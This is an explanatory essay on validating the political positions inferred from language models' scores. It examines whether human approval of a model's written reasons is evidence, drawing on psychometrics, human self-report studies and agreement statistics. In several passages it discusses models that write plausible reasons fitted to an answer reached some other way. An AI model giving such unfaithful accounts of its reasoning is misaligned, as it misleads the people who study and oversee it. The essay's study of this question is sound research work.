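# Can Human Judgements of an AI's Reasoning Validate the Positions It Expresses?

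## What is measured when an AI is asked for its position

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. People ask them about contested moral and political questions, such as immigration and abortion, so researchers have tried to find out what positions the models hold. *Position* here means whatever an AI favours on a contested question, as far as an observer can infer it from the AI's outputs. Most researchers borrow instruments made for humans. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests models on politicians' social media posts, lists the usual ones: established political questionnaires, sets of predefined statements, and voting-advice applications, the websites that match a voter's answers with the parties' programmes. The researchers score the model's answers and infer a position from the scores.

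Models also write reasons for their answers. Some researchers ask people whether these reasons support the answers, and report the rate of agreement as evidence that the scores measure what they should. Whether agreement shows this depends on what the scores are and what the people judged.

### From the prompt to the published score

Take an invented example. A researcher gives a model the statement "A city should ban private cars from its centre" and asks for a rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with reasons. The model returns a 4 and this paragraph:

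> Cars fill city-centre streets, pollute the air and injure pedestrians. Shops have prospered in every city that has banned cars. Deliveries and disabled residents would need exemptions, and the buses would have to improve first.

By this point the researcher has chosen, among other things, the wording, the direction of the scale, and whether the reasons come before or after the number. The order matters because a model generates text in sequence, and each new piece depends on the text before it. If the number comes first, the written reasons cannot have caused it, because they did not exist yet. If the reasons come first, the model computes the number from text that includes them, though how much they contribute remains open.

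Researchers then have to turn the output into data. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for putting questionnaires to language models, distinguishes three ways to do this. In restricted generation, researchers prompt the model to reply with one of the options, and the software may block everything else. The 4 in the example is a *self-given score* of this sort, meaning that the model itself produced the number.

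In open generation the model writes freely, and a judge, often a second language model, classifies the text afterwards. If the researcher had asked only for an opinion on car bans, the paragraph would have come back without a number, and the judge would have added a *judge-assigned score*, which might well be a 5. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) shows how many decisions can go into turning such scores into a published position. Two judges use a scale from 0 to 10 to score only the answers that take a position or assert some default. The study records refusals as a separate outcome and drops answers on which the judges disagree. It defines a system's position as the mean score of its first answers in conversations where the user has no persona, counting only answers that took a position. GPT-5.5 took a position in over 90 percent of its answers, but other systems refuse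 often, so their estimates can rest on a smaller and possibly unusual subset. A robustness check scores every refusal as a 5, the middle of the scale, which treats refusals as neutral answers.

The remaining method looks at probabilities. Before it produces each token (a word or piece of a word), a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A researcher with access to these figures can read off the probability of each rating at the point where the rating belongs. Suppose that for the car ban they are:

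| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The most probable rating is 4, and the average weighted by probability is 3.63. If the software picks a rating at random according to these probabilities, the model will return a 3 or lower in about 40 runs out of 100, presumably with a different paragraph of reasons each time. Someone who reads the 4 and its reasons has therefore seen only one of the answers the model could have given.

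*Survey Response Generation* (2025), which compares methods for simulating human survey respondents, describes several problems with using token probabilities. Each option needs a token that identifies only that option. Many providers return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so an unlikely option may have no reported probability. The most likely first token also may not match the answer the model goes on to write, since a written answer may open with words like "My answer is". One remedy is to supply a fixed opening and read the probabilities after it. Researchers can also ask the model to write out a probability for every option, which *QSTN* also supports, but these figures are themselves generated text and may differ from the probabilities the model computed.

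So the same model can score 4, 3.63 or, from a judge, 5 on the same statement, and a paper could report any of these scores as the model's position on car bans.

### Four questions about one paragraph

Now bring in a *rater*, a person who reads the paragraph and judges it. The researcher could put any of these questions to her:

1. Does the paragraph support the 4? She sees both. This is a *support check*.
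2. Which score does the paragraph imply? She sees the paragraph with the 4 hidden. This is *answer recovery*.
3. Is it good reasoning?
4. Did this reasoning produce the 4?

Most people would answer yes to the support check, because the paragraph argues for a ban and then adds reservations, which is about what one expects from a 4. But raters who can't see the number may infer different ones. One might treat the exemptions as details of a ban that the model fully endorses, and answer 5. Another might read the clause about buses as a condition that most cities do not meet, and answer 3. Both might have accepted the 4 if they had seen it.

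The paragraph does badly on quality because its sentence about shops makes a sweeping claim without evidence, which a transport economist would mark down. She could still say that the paragraph supports the 4, because it argues for a ban, though poorly.

A reader can't tell from the paragraph whether the reasons in it produced the 4. The researcher might reverse the statement to "A city should keep its centre open to private cars" and get another 4 from the model, this time with a paragraph about shopkeepers and people who live far from a railway station. A habit of mild agreement would then explain both ratings better than either set of reasons does. Raters who saw the paragraphs one at a time could approve both.

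Researchers call reasoning *plausible* when a reader finds it a convincing ground for the answer, and *faithful* when it reflects what actually led the model to the answer. The car-ban paragraph may be plausible without being faithful. If the model had instead written "I usually give a 4 to proposals about city policy", a rater would reject that as a reason for banning cars, but it might still be faithful. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier research that a model's written reasoning may not reflect its internal computation. This matters for the fourth question but hardly at all for the support check, which a rater can answer correctly regardless of what happened inside the model.

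### Reliability and construct validity

Psychologists have long measured traits that nobody can inspect directly, and their vocabulary also applies to language models. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Putting the car-ban statement to the model twice tests reliability. Comparing its rating with the advice it gives a mayor drafting a traffic plan comes much closer to a test of validity. Campbell and Fiske treat the difference as one of degree, since methods can be more or less independent.

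They insist on different methods because every test's scores partly reflect its format as well as its subject. In one of their examples, a study of schoolchildren published in 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). But their ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates' ratings of two different traits therefore agreed far more closely than the two measures of courtesy did. Anyone who had only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that they were sound.

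Validating a measure therefore requires two kinds of evidence. Measures of the same trait should agree (*convergent* evidence), and measures of different traits should differ (*discriminant* evidence). If a model rates car bans, lower taxes and longer school days all at 4, the ratings may reflect the agreement scale rather than the model's positions. Campbell and Fiske add that a response habit one researcher wants to remove may be the trait another wants to study, so what counts as contamination depends on the claim.

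Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss how to validate a test when there is no accepted measure to check it against. A *construct* is an attribute that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. Their example is a test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Someone who uses the test only to predict sweating needs no further evidence. Someone who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might instead measure academic ambition. The test also correlates with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness (.45) and with an established anxiety scale (.68), but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Construct validity is the degree to which all such evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure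 of the attribute it is named after, and Cronbach and Meehl warn against concluding that a test simply "is valid".

They also warn that human judgements are fallible measures. Suppose a psychologist checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist is also working from a sample of behaviour, and may have called a relaxed patient rigid because he straightened a desk blotter. Calling the rating a "criterion" does not make it more accurate. The same applies when a person reads a model's paragraph and concludes that the model favours a ban.

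*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a test score, not to the test itself. The model's score of 4 may be good evidence of how it answers this item, weaker evidence that it favours restricting traffic, and very poor evidence that it leans left. Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test can be too narrow for the construct, as when one statement about cars is used to measure environmental politics, or something irrelevant can affect the score, such as a habit of agreeing.

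### Kinds of evidence, and where the human check belongs

The standard handbook for test developers, the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* in its 2014 edition, sorts the evidence for an interpretation by source. Applied to the claim that the model favours restricting cars, the sources look like this:

| Source of evidence | What it would have to show |
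|---|---|
| Test content | The statements cover traffic policy, and more of it than outright bans |
| Response processes | The model arrives at its ratings by way of considerations about cars and cities |
| Internal structure | Ratings of parking fees, cycle lanes and car bans relate to one another as the theory expects |
| Relations to other variables | The ratings match the model's advice and free writing, and do not merely track its readiness to agree |
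| Consequences | Any harm from using the score does not stem from a flaw in the measurement |

Messick divides validity into six aspects. He requires empirical evidence that respondents engage in the kind of thinking a task is meant to call for, as well as experts' judgement that the task calls for it. This evidence can come from response times, eye movements, or think-aloud sessions.

The human check of a model's paragraph of reasons should not be classed as evidence about response processes just because the paragraph resembles a think-aloud session. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026), which uses model reasoning to work out what skills test items require, notes that specialists treat examinees' spoken reports as valid only under stated conditions. They code the reports against external criteria and do not accept them as a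 transparent record of thought. The paper applies the same rule to a model's reasoning steps. A support check has no external criterion, because it compares the paragraph only with the number the model gave with it.

What the check can show depends on whether a judge or the AI itself assigned the score. A judge's score is a reading of the paragraph, so a person who reads the same paragraph with the answer hidden and also arrives at 4 has tested that reading directly. The American Educational Research Association extends response-process evidence to scorers for this purpose, to check whether they apply the intended criteria or respond to something irrelevant, such as the handwriting in an essay. When the AI scores itself, the paragraph is a second output of the same run, and a rater's agreement shows that the two outputs fit together. On Campbell and Fiske's scale of independence, the two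 outputs are far from being two different methods, because a single model produced both from a single prompt.

The raters are also scorers, and fluent prose may affect them as neat handwriting affects an examiner. Answer recovery has a further problem, for which Cronbach and Meehl supply a precedent. Psychologists once measured "empathy" by how well a judge could predict the questionnaire answers of a person he had briefly observed. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on traits of the judge that affected how he saw anyone, so they were not evidence that he had read that particular person well. Similarly, a rater who guesses the 4 may have read the paragraph closely, or she may expect chat assistants to moderately approve of car bans.

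### What having a position could mean

All of this assumes that there is something for the score to measure. On the most modest reading, a position is only a pattern in one test, such as a model's tendency to return a 4 when given a particular statement in a particular format. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar case with hunger, which a researcher could define as the time since an animal last ate. A claim about the model's pattern requires repeated runs and a careful report of the procedure, and it gives no basis for predicting what the model will do when a user asks for help with a letter to the council.

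A more ambitious reading treats the position as a stable disposition. In Cronbach and Meehl's general form, whoever has the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with some stated probability. Evidence for a disposition therefore has to come from many situations. *Whose Side Are You On?* applies this idea to politicians' posts. For each post, it asks the model directly about alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support, and also has the model reply to the post and comment on it. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) takes tests of sexism, racism and morality and checks whether models answer consistently when the items change form or the answer options appear in reverse order. It also examines convergent validity and ecological validity, which concerns whether a score remains valid in realistic use. Checking consistency matters because, according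 to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a methodological paper on psychological research with language models, changes in punctuation can reverse a model's apparent moral preferences.

Even a pattern that holds across many tests doesn't establish which property produces it. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed language models' results on ability tests using the statistical models that psychologists use to infer mental abilities from test scores. The dominant factor these methods extracted appeared to be a proxy for model size. Similarly, a dominant factor in a model's political answers could be labelled a political position when it actually reflects caution or a tendency to please.

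Finally, a position could be an internal state, meaning something in the model's computation that represents a favourable view of car bans and causes the ratings. The model's behaviour can be evidence for or against such a state, but different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Supporting this reading requires measurements inside the model, or experiments that change a suspected cause and observe whether the answer changes, and a rater's approval of the paragraph provides neither.

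### How often researchers examine validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic survey of current practice, though it covers tests of language models in general, few of which concern political positions. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts coded the benchmarks' definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

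Bean and colleagues found that 53.4 percent of the papers they reviewed presented some evidence of construct validity. The standard was lenient, since an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better could count. The papers compared their benchmark with others of similar phenomena in 35.2 percent of cases, and with a more realistic setting in 31.2 percent. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Most papers (78.2 percent) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues often found this problem in alignment benchmarks, which may try to measure something like "harmlessness".

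These percentages are based on human judgements. When two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged .524, where 1 would be perfect, so the percentages are approximate. The inclusion rules also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Language models did at least part of the scoring in 17.1 percent of the benchmarks, and human raters in 13.0 percent. Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers who use such ratings describe who the raters were, check whether groups of raters differ, and report the spread of their judgements along with the average.

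## What follows if raters say the reasoning supports the answer

Suppose researchers take this advice. They describe their raters, report how far the judgements varied, and find that raters who saw each explanation beside its score endorsed 95 percent of them. To conclude from this that the model holds the positions its scores indicate, they need a chain of five claims:

1. Raters say that the reasoning supports the answer.
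2. The reasoning does support the answer.
3. The reasoning shows what led the model to the answer.
4. The same considerations would lead the model to a similar answer in other wordings and other situations.
5. The model holds the position.

### Testing each step

Claim 2 usually follows from claim 1, since most people can tell whether a paragraph argues for or against a car ban. But the car-ban paragraph could also support a 3 or a 5, so raters saying that it supports a 4 doesn't show that 4 fits it best.

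The step to claim 3 is the weak one because claim 3 is about what caused the model to answer 4. Support depends only on the content of the paragraph and the number, so the paragraph would support the 4 just as well if a town councillor had written it and the model had supplied only the number.

Claim 4 doesn't follow from claim 3 either. In the invented example, the model rates the car ban 3 or lower in about 40 runs out of 100, and the paragraph from every run could be faithful. Faithful reasoning shows why the model gave an answer in one run, but not how often it would give that answer.

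Claim 5 adds little to claim 4 if a position is a stable disposition, and much more if it is an internal state.

Researchers could try to reach claim 4 without claim 3 by putting the question to the model in many forms and situations. That would be a sound way to establish a disposition, but the human check would add nothing, because counting answers doesn't require reading the model's reasoning. The check is worth doing only if raters' approval is evidence about where the answer came from, or if it catches a more ordinary fault, such as the model reading the scale backwards.

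A judge-assigned score describes only the text, so an argument based on it doesn't need claim 3. It does still need evidence that what the model wrote once is representative of what it would write in general.

### Three accounts of the same paragraph

Raters would approve the car-ban paragraph under at least three accounts of how it came about.

The model may have reached its answer of 4 by weighing pollution, injuries and trade, which counted in favour of a ban, against the buses and the exemptions, which counted against a 5. If so, removing the point about buses should raise the rating.

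The 4 may instead have come first, perhaps from a habit of mild agreement with policy proposals, and the model may then have written reasons to fit it. This can happen even when the reasons appear first in the output, if the model's computation already favoured a 4 before it wrote any of them.

The model may also be imitating a familiar kind of text in both the number and the paragraph. Many newspaper columns support a car ban and then ask for exemptions and better buses. A model trained on such columns can reproduce the qualified approval along with the usual qualifications, without either one determining the other.

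Under each of these accounts, the paragraph fits its number, so raters should approve it. The accounts differ on what would happen if someone intervened, for instance by deleting the sentence about buses or adding a hint that favours a 2, and only such experiments can tell them apart. More than one account can also be true at once.

A model could still have a position even if it fitted its reasons to its answer or was imitating people. A model that reliably imitates supporters of car bans will probably advise a mayor as a supporter would, and on the dispositional reading, that counts as having a position. The score would then be correct, but not because of anything the raters had found out.

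### How well people explain their own answers

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people by controlling an influence on someone's answer and then asking for an explanation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed this research and added small experiments of their own. In one, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

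In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when the researchers asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students could recall the word pairs but almost never gave them as reasons for their answers. They said, for example, that Tide is the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

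People also named causes that made no difference. The researchers had 152 students read a harrowing selection from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some versions left out a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on the emotional impact students reported, yet 86 percent of those who read it believed it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain an answer by judging which causes would be plausible, not by consulting a memory of how they reached it. The main evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a job applicant's file and then judged her. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, to calculate how much each one affected the judgements. The women reported how much they thought each detail had influenced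 them. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect their own judgements. The table gives the correlations.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Likeability | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Readers' reports were accurate for intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but otherwise bore almost no relation to the truth. In every case, the reports agreed with the guesses of people who had only guessed. Nisbett and Wilson therefore suggest that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. However, each correlation is based on only five details, so the exact values deserve little weight.

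A rater who reads a model's paragraph is in much the same situation as those observers. She approves a reason because it seems a plausible cause of the answer. If the explanation is wrong but arose because it was plausible, her approval can't expose the error. The real cause, like the position of the stockings, isn't in the text, and she has little reason to look for it. An explanation can therefore satisfy an outsider and still be wrong about the cause, though this doesn't show that language models produce explanations as people do.

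Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people also mostly failed. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And a hidden influence can be one cause among several, so the reason a person gave may also have been real. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that their data don't withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which subjects guess what an experimenter expects. It also objects that the comparison with observers confounds the test. That objection has some force, since an observer may guess correctly what the subject knows directly. This could have happened with the judgements of intelligence, but the readers' reports on the other three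 judgements were inaccurate whatever they were based on.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the best-known defence of such reports, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can accurately report what they are attending to, or have just attended to, because it is still in short-term memory. False reports arise, they argue, when people are asked about something they never attended to and have to infer the answer. In one experiment they cite, people said where they would put a card before sorting it, and they put it there on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But Ericsson and Simon accept that the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies did no better than observers, and they warn that motives and reasons may not be available for report at all. Their defence therefore applies better to someone who describes what she is doing as she sorts cards than to someone who explains afterwards why she favours a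 car ban.

By that standard, reasoning that a model writes before its score is more interesting than reasons it adds later. But the standard comes from a theory of human memory. Ericsson and Simon insist that anyone who uses verbal reports needs at least a rudimentary theory of how the reports come about, just as anyone who weighs objects needs one of how a balance works. A support check doesn't provide such a theory for a language model.

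The closest human parallel to a model giving reasons for an answer it did not reach by reasoning comes from experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has altered their choice. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the design that Johansson and colleagues used in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected, and people could be led to invent reasons.

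Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the idea to moral opinions. They surveyed participants on paper about general principles and about dilemmas being debated in the media, then used a magic trick to show them the reverse of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of two. They often argued coherently and unequivocally for the opposite of their original view.

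Anyone who read one of those arguments beside the altered answer would have to say it supported that answer. The results are less clear about the participants' original opinions. Some participants may never have had firm views on the question, and others may have come round to the altered answer while defending it. In either case, a reader couldn't have told from a coherent argument that the same person had given the opposite answer a few moments earlier.

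### What an endorsement is worth

How much an endorsement should count therefore depends on how often raters endorse explanations whose reasons did *not* lead to the answer. One way to estimate this is to tell the model which answer to defend. Take some invented figures: raters endorse 95 percent of a model's ordinary explanations, and 90 percent of its explanations for assigned answers. The *likelihood ratio* of an endorsement compares how probable it is under the two hypotheses. Here it is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The rule for updating is

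odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

Someone who began with even odds that the reasons led to the answer now has odds of 1.06 to 1, a probability of about 51 percent. If raters had endorsed only 20 percent of the explanations for assigned answers, with the study's headline figure still at 95 percent, the odds would be 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83 percent.

| Endorsement rate for assigned answers | Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | Probability after an endorsement | Probability after a rejection |
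|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 1.90 | 66% | 9% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 83% | 6% |

The calculation treats 95 percent as the endorsement rate for reasoning that really did lead to the answer. Nobody can observe that rate, because nobody knows which of the ordinary explanations are genuine. The exact rate hardly matters, because even if raters endorsed every genuine explanation, a 90 percent endorsement rate for assigned answers would limit the ratio to 1.11 and the probability to 53 percent.

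Small ratios multiply across the many explanations in a study. If raters endorse 95 explanations out of 100 and reject 5, the combined ratio is about 5.3, which would raise even odds to a probability of 84 percent. This assumes that the judgements are independent, that all 100 explanations arose in the same way, and that the researchers know both endorsement rates exactly. In practice they would have only estimates of those rates, and with 100 explanations in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more roughly one time in five. If the true rate for assigned answers were also 95 percent, the 100 judgements would not change the odds.

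### Assigned answers and swapped answers

The check needs a control because the 95 percent can't be interpreted without knowing how often raters say the reasoning supports a randomly assigned answer. To find out, researchers would give the same model the same statements, assign answers from the scale at random, and ask for a paragraph supporting each. They would match these paragraphs to the ordinary explanations in length and in whether the number or the reasons come first, remove phrases such as "as you requested", and mix the two sets so that raters couldn't tell them apart. Some of the assigned answers will match the model's own, and the researchers should report those separately.

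If raters endorse both sets about equally, their approval can't distinguish reasons that led to an answer from reasons written to fit it. A large gap would be more informative but still ambiguous, because the model's defences of unwelcome answers may sound half-hearted and raters may react to the tone. Instructing the model to defend a 2 also only approximates a habit of answering 4. Habitual answers may be easier to defend, because they are often popular and good arguments for them are common. If so, the control would make the check look better than it is. The control also can't rule out imitation, since a model that imitates moderate newspaper columns may write worse paragraphs when it has to defend an extreme answer.

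Swapping the answers tests the earlier step from claim 1 to claim 2. The researchers keep the paragraph but put a different number beside it. If raters endorse the car-ban paragraph next to a 2, they are not really checking whether it supports the score. If they reject the 2 but accept both a 3 and a 5, the study should claim only that they can detect the direction of the model's answer, not its strength.

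Some reasons support opposite answers. Smith (1988), in *Random Probes of GSS Questions*, quotes two Americans who were asked whether they were afraid to walk alone near home at night. One was afraid, and explained that it was very quiet with few people on the street. The other was not, and explained that it was a very quiet neighbourhood where nothing had ever happened. Smith observes that anyone who read only the explanations might have assumed that the two people felt the same.

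### What a rejection is worth

Rejections are stronger evidence than endorsements, because raters who approve nearly everything would be expected to approve anyway. When raters endorse the reasoning for 90 percent of assigned answers, an endorsement raises the probability from 50 to 51 percent, while a rejection lowers it to 33 percent. A rejection can also cast doubt on the score itself. If a paragraph argues against car bans but comes with a score of 4, the model may have misread the scale or the software may have recorded the wrong number, and the researcher no longer knows whether to believe the paragraph or the score.

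But a score can be right even when its explanation doesn't support it. The best evidence for this comes from the *random probe*, which Howard Schuman published in 1966 as a way to check survey questions. Interviewers ask around 50 randomly chosen respondents per question to explain the option they have just chosen. A coder then tries to predict the option from the explanation, which is a form of answer recovery. Researchers still ask respondents why they chose a particular option. Behr et al. call this category-selection probing and consider it particularly suitable for assessing validity, because it can show that respondents interpret a question in different ways.

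Smith reports that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, used the technique in 1984 on 25 questions, with about 55 to 65 respondents for each. Predictions matched the actual answers 87 percent of the time, the same figure Schuman found in East Pakistan with entirely different questions. No prediction was possible from 6 percent of the explanations, 4 percent led to a wrong prediction, and 3 percent of respondents could not explain their answer. Smith acknowledges that the coding was subjective. A research assistant did all of it, and Smith independently coded some or all of the responses to 12 questions. The two agreed more than 90 percent of the time.

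Smith found that few of the failures came from respondents misunderstanding the question or contradicting themselves. Some had explained why they didn't choose a different option. One respondent talked about not wanting to be in the navy, and the coders guessed the lowest level of happiness, but the answer had been "pretty happy". Others gave relevant explanations that were too short to be useful, such as attributing their social class to income without saying how much they earned. The coders could almost always tell that someone agreed with a statement, but sometimes couldn't tell whether the person agreed strongly. An exact rating on a 1–5 scale may therefore be hard to recover from a paragraph.

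The rate of correct predictions fell to about 55 percent when respondents were asked to explain where they had placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Many repeated the label or said they had a gut feeling, and Smith concludes that this question, unlike the others, was a substantial problem for respondents. It is also the question closest to asking about the overall political leanings that researchers try to attribute to AI systems.

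People can hold a strong opinion that they explain poorly. Smith suggests that an attitude acquired in childhood may be both deeply held and stable, even though the person can say only that something is wrong. Many people could not say why blue is their favourite colour. So people, at least, can hold a position without passing the check, and if raters reject the reasoning, researchers should examine the score more closely before discarding it.

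Survey researchers use the random probe to check whether respondents understood a question as intended, which is a more modest aim than inferring an AI's positions. A match of 87 percent is good evidence that respondents understood the question, but not evidence of what caused their answers. A coder who read "it's the best-known detergent" and predicted "Tide" would have been scored as correct, even though a word pair may have prompted the answer. If answer recovery were used in the same way on an AI, it could show that the model's numbers and words concern the same question and agree in direction.

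### When the number and the comment measure different things

Two studies from 2026 give another reason why a sound score can come with an explanation that doesn't match it. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) used surveys of about 10,000 American baseball fans. The fans had rated their day at the ballpark from 0 to 10, and the next question repeated each fan's rating and asked for the reason. GPT-4.1 then predicted the ratings from the comments alone. It predicted 36 percent of them exactly and 67 percent to within one point, with a correlation of .82 between predicted and actual ratings. Its predictions were about one point too low on average. Any two of three runs gave identical predictions 87 percent of the time, so random variation in the model can explain few of the errors.

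Many of the large errors involved fans who gave a high rating and then wrote about what had annoyed them. One fan who gave a 10 wrote that everything was great but complained about paying $40 for parking, and the model predicted a 5. Another gave the day a 10 and commented that this particular game was a 2. Hong and colleagues conclude that fans rate the whole experience but comment on whatever stood out. They also cite earlier research in which survey respondents and trained coders each classified the respondents' written answers. Agreement beyond chance was only .46, so the two groups often disagreed about what the answers meant.

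Changing the prompt and the model didn't close the gap. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata found in *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) that telling the model to look for an overall verdict and not to overreact to isolated complaints raised agreement within one point from 67 to 69 percent. Switching to GPT-5.2 cancelled that gain. The kind of comment mattered far more. Excluding a smaller model that did worse, agreement was 83 to 86 percent for clearly positive comments and only 42 to 44 percent for comments that mentioned negative details.

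Hong and colleagues work for a company whose platform did the scoring, and they concede that the difference between verdict and comment may not be the whole explanation. Language models may give too much weight to negative words, and fans may rate their day generously out of politeness or loyalty. Predictions by human readers would help separate these possibilities. Still, a strict rater would reject the 10 from a fan who complained about parking, even though the fan also wrote that everything was great. An AI that gives the car ban a 5 and then writes mostly about buses and exemptions might likewise be reporting the points most worth mentioning. The mismatch wouldn't show whether the score or the paragraph was the better guide to its position.

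## What agreement statistics measure

Studies usually summarise raters' judgements of an AI's reasoning with an agreement statistic. That statistic can measure any of three comparisons, and reports often don't distinguish between them.

Suppose two raters and an LLM judge each score the car-ban paragraph without seeing the AI's own score of 4. Comparing the two raters shows whether people read the text alike, and comparing a rater with the LLM judge shows whether the judge could replace her. Only comparing a rater's score with the 4 shows whether the text conveys the AI's own answer. A study can therefore report excellent agreement between its raters and its LLM judge and still have no evidence about the AI's score. In a support check, raters don't produce scores, so agreement with the AI's score is the endorsement rate.

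*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, a statistical paper on yes-or-no ratings, notes that researchers often call agreement between two raters "reliability" and agreement between a rater and a gold standard "validity". Neither word fits the comparison with the AI's score, because neither the AI's number nor the rater's is a gold standard for the AI's position. The figure is easier to interpret next to the agreement among raters. For answer recovery, the combinations suggest the following:

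| Rater with rater | Rater with self-given score | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | People read the text alike, and it conveys the AI's number. What produced the number remains open |
| High | Low | The text conveys a different answer, the AI misread the scale, or all the raters misread the text in the same way |
| Low | High | The study averaged the ratings, so that individual errors cancelled out |
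| Low | Low | The text is ambiguous, the instructions are unclear, or the raters were careless. The check can't show whether the score fits |

The pattern in the third row is almost impossible without averaging, because if two raters' scores each correlate at .90 with the AI's, they must correlate with each other at .62 or more.

### The coefficients

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It makes no allowance for agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa does:

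κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of agreement. Pe is the proportion expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random but kept her own rate of saying "supports". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything lower.

Plain kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit when ratings are close. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings one point apart get 3/4 of full credit with linear weights and 15/16 with quadratic weights.

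Both versions of kappa need exactly two raters. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number, even when each rater judges only some of the items, as is common with crowdworkers. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The researcher chooses how to count disagreement for categories, ranks or numbers.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the total variation in numerical ratings that comes from real differences between the items. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes several versions. They differ in whether they apply to a single rater or the average of several, and in whether raters must give the same numbers (absolute agreement) or only ratings that rise and fall together (consistency).

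*Pearson's r* measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. With x and y as the paired ratings and x̄ and ȳ as their means,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Subtracting the means removes any constant difference between the two sets. Suppose an AI gives four statements the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the raters who read its reasoning give 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every deviation from the mean is the same in both sets, so r is exactly 1, although the raters never once chose the AI's number. For these same ratings, the coefficients range from below 0 to exactly 1:

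| Statistic | Data it suits | Value when raters are always one point above |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two raters | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories, two raters | 0.33 (linear), 0.71 (quadratic) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers, any number of raters, gaps allowed | 0.71 (for numbers) |
| ICC, single rater | Numbers, two or more raters | 0.77 (absolute agreement), 1 (consistency) |
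| Pearson's r | Numbers, two sets of ratings | 1 |

All of these values are correct, but they suit different claims. If a study claims only that an AI favours car bans more than road tolls, only the order of the scores has to be right, and r or a consistency ICC may be enough. If it claims that the AI "agrees" with car bans because it scored 4, the level of the score has to be right, and r can't establish that.

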